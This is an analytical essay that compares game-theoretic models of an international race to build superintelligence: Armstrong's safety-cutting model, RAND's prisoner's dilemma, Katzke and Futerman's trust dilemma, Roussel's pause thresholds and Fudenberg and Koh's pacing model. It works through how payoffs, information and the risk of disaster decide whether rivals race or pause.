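Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.15. The laggard can win only if its safety is more than 0.15 below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can therefore get almost *s* − 0.15 by undercutting, which is its chance of winning safely. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *W*)*s*, because the leader might still cause a disaster. Undercutting pays if

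*s* − gap > (1 − *W*)*s*, or in other words *s* > gap / *W*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that won't let the laggard overtake it, which is gap / *W*, or 1 if the gap is larger than *W*. The laggard's safety level is lower.

| Gap | *W* | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 85% |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 83% |
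| 0.30 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this point gradually. In the second row, if both teams begin with complete safety, the laggard expects to lose and get 0.7, but by cutting its safety to 0.84 it would win and get 0.84. The leader responds by cutting its own safety to 0.98, which puts it back in front. They keep cutting in turn until the leader's safety is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.35. The leader now expects 0.5 instead of 1, and the laggard 0.35 instead of 0.7. Both would keep the higher amounts if the laggard could make a binding promise not to undercut.

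The leader would take every precaution if it had no rival, and it takes risks only because the laggard would otherwise overtake it. The model supports the claim that one state's willingness to take risks can force its rival to take them too. The effect is strongest when the two are almost level.

A promise to share the prize would help, because it lowers *W*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model. Suppose *W* is 1 and every competitor pledges 80% of any winnings to good causes. If they consider giving the money away 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective *W* falls to about 0.29. With a gap of 0.15, the leader's safety then rises from 0.15 to 0.51. Aschenbrenner's offer to China would come too late in this model, because the laggard must hear the promise before it decides how much risk to take. The promise must also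 be believable, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger across the possible sizes of the gap. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is 1, a team that abandons all precautions gains an advantage equal to the difference in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 2, the advantage is half that difference, so skipping precautions matters less.

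The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Not knowing one's own capability sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research at the time. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *W* | μ | No capabilities known | Only own known | All known |
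|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. In the second row, such a team can raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point if it cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99. But it already has an even chance of winning, and if it wins, the cut adds a one-percentage-point risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal, so the team has no reason to cut its safety.

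If teams know only their own capabilities, strong teams expect to win and are careful, while weak ones take more risks. If they know everyone's, the danger comes from close races, however strong the teams are. In the second row, knowing the rival's capability as well as one's own raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. In the third row, where *W* is smaller and μ is low, the extra knowledge makes teams safer, although the paper's abstract presents it as a general rule that more knowledge means more danger.

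Governments need to see what a rival is doing to check that it is keeping an agreement, but if there is no agreement, the same information can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes trust harder to build. Their model can't be used to weigh these effects against each other, because the teams choose once and at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that teams in such a model never get to see a rival stop and respond by stopping too.

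### More than two teams

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. With *W* at 1, μ at 2 and all capabilities known, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 5 and *W* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

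*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that competition increases the danger. In its economic model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they spend a larger share on speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's news service that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm might as well try to win.

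Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. That seems to favour combining each country's AI companies into one national project, but a merger could raise *W* if it turned commercial rivals into military ones. If five companies with *W* at 0.5 became two national projects with *W* at 1, the chance of disaster would stay at 67%, assuming μ is 1 and all capabilities are known. If *W* stayed at 0.5 after the merger, the chance of disaster would fall to 42%.

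### When luck affects the result

In the original model the slightest lead guarantees victory, so two equal teams abandon safety completely at any *W* above 0. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result. Their parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the higher score wins. With a lead of 0.15 after subtracting safety, a state wins 50% of the time if *m* is 0, 71% if it is 6, and 95% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, they recover the formula min(1, gap / *W*).

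Luck usually makes a race safer, because cutting corners becomes a less reliable way to win. It also changes how information affects safety. In an example with *W* at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing the rival's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if *m* is above 6, and safer if *m* is below 6. Publishing progress is therefore most dangerous late in a race, when developers know what works and small leads are decisive.

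Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid progress in AI could create the same pressure without good reason. In 2023 they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Progress since then has weakened that example, but it also suggests that *m* has risen, which would make the race more dangerous.

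Their Cold War examples concern information. In October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its progress by launching Sputnik, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite. Soviet leaders also exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead, the Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases fit the model's predictions about competition but are weaker evidence about safety, because building more missiles is different from taking fewer precautions with each one.

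Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's work can cause a disaster too. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own care protects it less. They also find that a state cuts safety further when its rival is less worried about a disaster. They expect autocracies to worry less than democracies, based on research on how the two treat casualties in war. That research may not apply to AI, but the result holds whatever the reason one government worries less than another.

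### When a close race is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a conclusion that partly contradicts the original model. In the paper's model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they can deploy it or wait. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. The state that is behind still has some chance of winning.

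If *W* is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But if *W* is high and the laggard's technology has a good chance of working, the laggard deploys it before fully understanding it. The danger would fall if the laggard caught up, because it could then get the same power from a version it understood better. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is a little behind and can win only by taking a shortcut, while runners who are level have less need to cheat and those far behind give up.

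Aschenbrenner's long lead is therefore safer than a short one in the original model, but not always in this one. An American lead that left China frightened but still able to win could be more dangerous than a tie or a much longer lead. Stafford and colleagues think reducing hostility may work better than having other countries help the laggard. In their model, a lower *W* never increases the danger.

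They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with *W* at 0.3, both states hold back from using the most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If research lowers that risk to 16%, they always use it, and the race becomes more dangerous. Research beyond that point does reduce the danger, because both states are already using the most powerful version. A state that finds a partial safety fix might therefore do better to wait until it has a larger improvement to share.

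In some models, working safely can win. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever strategy is doing best. In a short race where unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, developers settle on safe work if the risk of disaster is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they work unsafely, although they would all do better by working safely. Below 33%, they all do better by working unsafely. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, safe developers usually do better.

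### What the model assumes about disaster and inevitability

In the original model, *W* measures the loss from coming second as a fraction of the loss from a disaster, which has no separate number of its own. A disaster is therefore worse than a rival's victory when *W* is below 1, and equally bad when *W* is 1. Suppose a state would lose everything it values in the race by coming second, but five times as much in a disaster. *W* should then be 0.2 rather than 1, which raises the leader's safety from 0.15 to 0.75 when the gap is 0.15. The most alarming results therefore depend on officials believing that defeat is about as bad as extinction. Roussel and colleagues use a separate number for the loss from a disaster, which makes this judgement easier to see.

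The model also assumes, optimistically, that any team can make its system completely safe if it goes slowly enough. Nobody yet knows how to do that for superintelligence. If the best available precautions gave a safety of only 0.6, even a team with an enormous lead would cause a disaster four times in ten.

The original model assumes that some team will build superintelligence, so it cannot show that this is inevitable. Even a team that chooses complete safety has to stay in the race, and the team with the highest score always produces either a working system or a disaster. Stafford and colleagues let states wait, but in the main version of their model, knowledge keeps growing until some state can deploy the technology without risk, and one always does. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that states enter the race, but they suggest that a better model would let states stay out, since most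 have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

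## Three analyses of whether a state gains by stopping

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can choose how careful to be, but they can't leave the race. Three later analyses address whether a state would gain by holding back, and at first they seem to contradict each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, shows when racing is the dominant strategy. Katzke and Futerman think the game is a trust dilemma, because a technology worth racing for would make the race disastrous. Roussel and colleagues, most of them at KU Leuven, calculate how bad a disaster would have to be for a state to do better by stopping.

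### When racing is the dominant strategy

In the RAND model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that moves resources from safety to speed. One of them will certainly develop AGI. The first to do so gets *A*, and the other gets *B*, the benefit of adopting what its rival has built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c* when AGI arrives, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

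A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*. Its gain, before it counts the danger, is

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

Racing is the dominant strategy if *g* is larger than *c*. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, so *g* is 2. The table shows what one country gets when *c* is below *g* and when it is above.

| *c* | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Game |
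|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Trust dilemma |

Abraham and colleagues do not say which row describes the United States and China, although their report's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma. They think it depends on whether the two governments come to agree that the danger exceeds the prize.

Even in the second row, a country needs some confidence in its rival. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above *g*/*c*. This threshold is two thirds when *c* is 3 and one tenth when *c* is 20. In this model, a growing danger first removes the temptation to race alone and then lowers the trust that a pause requires.

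Racing is the best response to racing in the RAND model, however large *c* becomes. This follows from the assumption that both countries bear the full cost *c* as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful country gets to AGI first. A country whose rival is racing therefore can't reduce the danger by being careful, and it may as well try to win. If the cost fell only when the accelerating country won, a careful country could prevent a disaster by winning. With the same numbers, it would do better to hold back alone once *c* was above 8. Abraham and colleagues consider games in which holding back is better whatever the rival does, but they dismiss them as unrealistic because such games require the slower country to be more likely to win in their model, though not under this alternative assumption.

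They also consider a longer race, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the simpler version each country picks a pace and keeps to it. Let *a* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and let *h* be how much more a country earns per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. Neither country wants to break a mutual baseline if

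*h* > (*g* − *c*) × *a* / (1 − *a*).

In the first row of the table, *g* − *c* is 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back has to yield only 0.11 more per round to cancel the temptation. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 1 more.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a distant arrival makes cooperation easier. That is true only if holding back pays better in the meantime. Suppose instead that accelerating pays better, and take the second row, where *c* exceeds *g* by 1. The mutual baseline then survives an extra income from accelerating of up to 1 per round when AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, but only up to 0.11 when it has a 10% chance. A distant danger does little to discourage a country that is making money now. It isn't obvious which case applies to AI, since companies spend enormous sums to go faster and also earn more when they have a better model. (In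 a further version, where either country punishes a breach by accelerating for good, cooperation can last if AGI is far enough away and mutual restraint earns more than mutual acceleration.)

Several of the paper's stated limitations would change the game. The country that comes second might do better than the first, for example by copying what works. *B* would then be larger than *A*, *g* would be negative, and no country would have a reason to accelerate. Accelerating might also cause small accidents and a public backlash that slowed the country down, which would bring *x* closer to one half.

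The most important limitation for the inevitability argument is that the model assumes AGI arrives whatever the two countries choose. Its baseline is a pace of development that incurs none of the cost *c*, not a pause. The model can therefore show that two governments might develop AGI recklessly when they could have developed it carefully, but not that they are bound to develop it.

### Whether a decisive prize makes the race self-defeating

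Katzke and Futerman start from two beliefs held by advocates of racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and act above all to survive, a view scholars of international relations call defensive realism. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should expect three dangers from a race.

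One danger is war, since the state that is behind has a reason to attack before the leader finishes. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for an American project to avoid this, each with a problem. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but satellites and spies can track data centres, electricity use and the movements of researchers. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, since a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to bomb the project.

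The second danger is loss of control, which is most likely during the same rapid jump in capability that would make an advantage decisive. Losing control would also be most dangerous with a system that could defeat every army. The third danger is the end of liberal democracy in the country that wins. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup far easier. A race also requires speed and secrecy, which would leave the public little chance to set limits in advance.

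Katzke and Futerman infer that each state would prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to. That is a trust dilemma. (The payoff table in their paper has two entries the wrong way round. As printed, a state that cooperates alone does better than one that defects alone, so cooperation would be dominant. Their text describes the intended game clearly enough.)

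The inference holds for a state that wants only to survive. Victory would give such a state nothing it didn't already have, so even a small danger makes building pointless if nobody else is building. The inference therefore depends mostly on defensive realism, which removes the temptation to race alone however large or small the danger is. A government that also wants supremacy has to weigh it against the risk of disaster. If that risk were 10%, the government would race even against a rival that was certain to hold back, provided it valued gaining supremacy more than a ninth as much as avoiding disaster.

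Katzke and Futerman say that the case for racing is about stopping an adversary rather than seeking dominance. But to show why China and Russia would feel threatened, they quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hopes that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The quotation is equally good evidence that some Americans hope for more than survival, and that hope makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

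A trust dilemma may also need more trust than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They write that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In their own example, superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, and domination by a rival counts as equally bad. Between two equal rivals, a state that holds back loses everything if its rival builds, while a state that builds has a 10% chance of losing everything if it builds alone and a 55% chance if both race. A state should therefore hold back only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will too. The required confidence falls to 50% if the chance of escape is one in three. So mutual restraint is an equilibrium even when the danger is small, as they claim, but a fragile one, and they need the three dangers together to be large.

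If a government considers domination much less bad than disaster, the argument changes again, this time in favour of restraint. Suppose disaster is ten times as bad as domination and a single project carries a 15% risk of disaster. Joining the race gives a state an even chance of avoiding domination, but it should join only if the second project keeps the total risk below about 19%. Katzke and Futerman argue that competition makes disaster more likely. If it raised the risk from 15% to 20%, a state would do better to let its rival go ahead alone. Pausing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so the state would not need to trust its rival. Their game remains a trust dilemma because they assume, as advocates of racing do, that domination is about as bad as extinction.

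### Would a race lead to war?

The step from a decisive weapon to a preventive war has drawn the most detailed criticism. James Fearon doubts that the weapon is possible. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that an attacker would need great confidence that its first strike would destroy all the other side's nuclear weapons, and that it could never test the plan for real. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities if missile defences became too good. If he is right, superintelligence gives no decisive advantage over a nuclear power, and there is much less to fight over. That would remove the main reason for racing more directly than Katzke and Futerman do. It doesn't refute their argument, which is about what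 follows if the advantage is decisive.

Leaders may not share Fearon's view, however. Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence in the same collection, thinks the risk of war depends more on what governments believe about AI than on what it can do. China might attack out of a fear that Fearon considers groundless. But Mueller also describes a possibility missing from Katzke and Futerman's three, that China's leaders might be content to come second. They could let American companies do the expensive work, collect the results by espionage and try to use the technology more effectively. A government with that plan would not want to bomb the laboratories it was copying. It would have to reject premise 2, that the first to build superintelligence gains a lasting advantage, so it wouldn't be racing to build it first either.

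There is some historical evidence for both sides. Mueller observes that deterrence usually works and that wars between states have been exceptional over the past 80 years. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's growing power. In a separate chapter, Sarah Kreps says the danger lies in the long period when neither side knows what the other has, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. That openness would be hard to achieve because races usually involve secrecy.

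Even if the risk of war is real, it may not encourage restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND analysis, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding the possibility of a pre-emptive strike intensifies competition, but cooperation becomes possible when Root adds existential risks that build up over time. The prospect of being attacked for building a weapon is a reason not to build it, as Katzke and Futerman say, but a state that may be attacked anyway has a reason to arm. Which effect is stronger depends on whether stopping would make the state safer.

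The third danger, to liberal democracy, gives the two governments different reasons for restraint. China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose, though they might fear the engineers or officers who ran the system. In either country, a person who expected to hold the concentrated power might want it, even though it threatens everyone else. Premise 6, that each state acts as one player, leaves out the possibility that a leader could gain from a race that harms the country.

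Katzke and Futerman apply earlier research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are more pessimistic than they are about whether an agreement could be checked. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter in the collection edited at RAND and the University of Pennsylvania places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence projects.

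### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel and colleagues try to find when the danger outweighs the prize. They give a safe win the value 1 and a safe loss the value 1 − *W*, where *W* is again the winner's advantage. A disaster is worth −*C* to each side, whichever side caused it. *C* is the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win, and it has no upper limit.

If *W* is 1, the loser gets 0. A *C* of 0 then means that disaster is no worse than losing the race, which is the worst disaster that Armstrong and colleagues' model allowed. A *C* of 1 means that disaster is twice as far below victory as defeat is, and a *C* of 9 means that it is ten times as far below. Roussel and colleagues calculate how high *C* has to be, but don't estimate its actual value.

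Each state either pauses or races. Racing raises a state's score by *r* but brings a risk *r* of disaster if that state wins, while a state that pauses and wins brings no such risk. The analysis sets *r* at 15%, citing surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median forecast of human extinction was nearer 5%, so 15% is an estimate for a wider range of catastrophes.

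Two more quantities determine who wins. The gap measures how far ahead the leader is, and σ measures uncertainty. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ)).

With no gap, the chance is 50%. The uncertainty σ is the inverse of the decisiveness parameter *m* that Emery-Xu and colleagues used (σ = 0.2 corresponds to *m* = 5), so even a short lead is nearly decisive when σ is small.

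Let *P* be a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. It does better to pause with a rival that is pausing if

*C* > (*W*/*r*)(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*r*/σ)) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues call this the cooperation threshold. A state does better to pause even while its rival races if

*C* > ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(1 − *P*)(e^(*r*/σ) − 1) − 1,

which they call the unilateral break threshold.

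In a worked example, two equal rivals have *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 68% of the time, and 85% of those wins are safe. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), or about 0.58 − 0.10*C*. This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 0.8, so neither state then gains by breaking a mutual pause.

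If both states race, each gets half of 0.85 minus the shared danger, which is 0.425 − 0.15*C*. A state that pauses against a racer wins only 32% of the time, but its wins are safe, so it gets 0.32 − 0.10*C*. Against a racer, pausing is better than racing when *C* is above about 2.2. The table shows one value of *C* in each range.

| *C* | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Game |
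|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Trust dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 | Pausing is dominant |

With σ at 0.1, luck matters less, and a racer has an 82% chance of beating an equal rival that pauses. The mutual pause is then stable only if *C* is at least about 1.6, and pausing alone is best only if *C* is at least about 8.9. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, they fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

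These values of *C* are less demanding than they may seem. A government with a *C* of 0.8 considers disaster a little less than twice as bad as defeat, and one with a *C* of 8.9 considers it ten times as bad. Many people would consider human extinction much more than ten times as bad as life under a rival's domination, though officials who think only about national survival might not.

When one state is ahead, the two have different thresholds, and four situations are possible:

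- **Preemption.** Both race, because each fears defeat more than disaster.
- **Trust.** Each will pause if the other does, and race if the other does.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, while the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Safe harmony.** Both pause, because racing no longer offers either of them enough.

Subversion bears on Aschenbrenner's plan for a long lead. Suppose σ is 0.2 and *W* is 1, as before, but one state leads by 0.2. The leader now wins 73% of the time when both make the same choice, and it is willing to pause alone once *C* reaches 0.7. The laggard joins it only when *C* reaches 1.6. With a lead of 0.5, the leader always prefers to pause, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches 2.3, because it is almost certain to lose if it stops. The leader's pause doesn't end the race, but it makes the race much safer. A laggard that far behind wins only 15% of the time,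 so the chance of disaster is about 2%, compared with 15% when two equal rivals race.

### A pause that somebody still wins

The model's most serious weakness is how it represents a pause. Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a moratorium on superintelligence, but when both states pause in the model, one of them still wins. The equal rivals in the example get 0.5 each because each has a 50% chance of supremacy. A mutual pause in the model is therefore a slower race with perfect precautions. Roussel and colleagues also intend σ to represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but it can't, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to one.

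A real moratorium would change the results. Suppose a state that pauses doesn't build anything, so a lone racer always reaches superintelligence first. Let *v* be the value of today's balance of power, on the scale where victory is 1 and defeat is 0. Two equal rivals will then keep a mutual pause if

*C* > (0.85 − *v*) / 0.15.

A government that considers the present balance no better than an even chance of victory or defeat has a *v* of 0.5, and its threshold is 2.3. If it is fairly content with the present balance and puts *v* at 0.8, its threshold is only 0.3. A real moratorium could therefore be harder or easier to keep than the one in the model. But a state would never gain by stopping alone, because its rival would go on to win with the same 15% risk. The model's finding that pausing alone can be rational depends on the assumption that the state that pauses can stay in the race.

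The thresholds are also sensitive to the size of the risk. The model assumes that the speed gained by racing is proportional to the risk. If racing instead brought the same speed as in the worked example but only a 5% risk, two equal rivals with σ at 0.2 would need a *C* of 4.3 to keep a mutual pause, up from 0.8. Safety researchers who disagree about whether the risk is 5% or 15% can therefore reach different conclusions about which game the two states are in.

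Roussel and colleagues assume that both governments have the same *C* and leave unequal beliefs for later work. In the worked example, concern in only one government does not produce a mutual pause. If one government has a *C* of 1.5 and the other has 0.5, the second races whatever the first does, so the first does better to race as well. If the more worried government has a *C* of 3, it pauses and its rival races on. The states also choose only once, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

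The paper's hopeful conclusion depends on evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. Roussel and colleagues cite a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and drew more than 30,000 signatures. They also cite a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of leading AI companies, and polls in which 43% of respondents worried about extinction and 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Their political evidence is President Biden's executive order on AI safety, a declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in November 2023, and the safety institutes that followed.

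Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, Britain and their partners. China signed the British declaration, but that is weak evidence of how its leaders would weigh disaster against defeat. The evidence is also getting old. Rendall and colleagues judge that the Trump administration has announced its intention to dominate AI while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe. Public worry about AI can grow without raising the *C* of the officials who decide. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised both the 2023 letter and the 2025 call for a ban, so they have a stake in the conclusion, although readers can check the algebra themselves.

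### What the three disagree about

To compare the analyses, suppose the same government appears in all three. It faces an equal rival, racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, and a state that races beats a more careful one 68% of the time. For the RAND model, assume also that *c* is 15% of the cost of a disaster. For Katzke and Futerman, assume that the government wants only to survive without being dominated and that a second racer adds no further risk.

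| Disaster compared with defeat | Abraham and colleagues | Katzke and Futerman | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Twice as bad | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| Ten times as bad | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma | Pausing is dominant |

All three analyses reach the same result in the middle row. Katzke and Futerman differ from the others in the first row because in their analysis, if both states hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and neither state falls under a rival's power. In the other two models, one state wins even if both are careful, so a careful state still has an even chance of defeat. Roussel and colleagues differ from the others in the last row because a careful state in their model may win and so prevent the disaster. In the RAND model, a state suffers the full harm of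 the disaster however careful it has been, and in Katzke and Futerman's analysis, a state that has given up building cannot win.

All three analyses use the same logic. People who call the contest a prisoner's dilemma and people who call it a trust dilemma disagree about how much victory is worth, how likely and how bad a disaster would be, and whether anyone can be safe if nobody wins. Making the game more elaborate doesn't settle those values. The title of the RAND report suggests that racing is rational, while the title of Roussel and colleagues' paper suggests that self-interest favours a moratorium. Yet under either model, an official who thinks disaster would be twice as bad as defeat should pause if there is good reason to think the other side will.

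## Models in which rivals watch and answer each other's speed

An official willing to pause still needs a reason to believe the other side will pause too. In a race that lasts for years, the reason may be that each side can see what the other is doing and respond. Models in which each side chooses only once leave this out.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two states, each round is worth 4 to a state that races alone, 3 to each if both pause, 1 to each if both race and 0 to a state that pauses alone. Each state pauses until it sees the other race, then races for good. Compared with continuing to pause, a state that breaks the pause gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. If the chance of another round is always δ, breaking the pause brings no net gain as long as δ is at least one third. If the rival takes *k* rounds to notice, the state that broke the pause gets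 4 in each of them, and the pause holds only if δ^*k* is at least one third. With δ at 0.9, the pause holds with a delay of up to ten rounds. With δ at 0.5, the rival has to notice after one. Racing can therefore be the dominant strategy in any single round and still leave a state worse off over the whole series than pausing would.

### A safety threshold that moves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who watch each other continuously. The paper was published in September 2026, the month Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. Each developer chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any moment. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do. There is no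 risk of disaster while the more capable developer's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, both developers face a hazard, which is the rate per year at which a disaster strikes and ends both their businesses. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, so that capability keeps level with safety.

A developer's profit grows at rate α when it advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both race, profits grow at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20 a year. If both pace, profits grow half as fast, at 0.10. Racing together therefore adds 0.10 a year to growth, while racing alone as the rival keeps pacing adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. These two increases, 0.10 and 0.25, mark the borders between three regions.

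| Hazard per year | Equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Only racing | The extra growth from racing together outweighs the danger |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing | Racing together is worse than pacing together, but racing alone would pay if the rival never responded |
| Above 0.25 | Only pacing | Racing past the threshold doesn't pay even if the rival never responds |

In general the borders are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. A hazard of 0.10 means roughly a 10% chance of disaster in a year spent above the threshold, and 0.25 means 22%.

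In the bottom region, no threat can sustain a pause. A developer that races is guaranteed to do at least as well as if both raced, and in this region that is better than what it would get from pacing. In the middle region, both developers would rather pace together, but each would race against a rival that was certain to race. The result therefore depends on what they expect of each other, as in a trust dilemma. One way to sustain pacing is to threaten to race permanently after any breach, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

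In the middle region, a developer that wrongly trusts its rival may lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a developer with a small lead slows down to keep level with safety while its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it could have had by racing from the start.

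Above the upper border, a developer with a head start would slow down for a while even if its rival were certain to keep racing, because there is no danger while the developer stays level with safety. This benefit ends when the rival catches up and crosses the threshold itself.

Faster safety research lowers both borders. When *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.04 and 0.10, because a developer that keeps level with safety gives up less speed. Stafford and colleagues found that a partial safety fix could tempt states into using a more dangerous technology. The opposite happens here because developers who keep level with safety can use the extra safety straight away.

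Developers that have already passed the threshold have to stop until safety catches up, and they will wait only for a limited time. In the illustrative case, with a discount rate of 30% a year (future profits count for less), two evenly matched developers would rather wait than race if safety needs less than about a year to catch up at a hazard of 0.15, or less than about 1.6 years at 0.20. If safety needs longer, they race. Governments that spend years negotiating while capability advances could lose an agreement that both would have kept if they had started earlier.

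In this model, even permanent pacing only delays superintelligence. At half speed, a system that was four years away would take eight. The model is relevant to whether rivals must build superintelligence dangerously, but it gives no reason to doubt the prediction that somebody will build it.

### When progress is hidden

Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. In their model, only deployed systems earn profits, create danger or are visible to the rival. A developer that secretly goes to full speed can therefore build a lead for the length of the lag before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it cannot erase the lead. With *g* at 0.5, a two-year lag gives the developer that sped up a permanent lead worth one year of full-speed progress.

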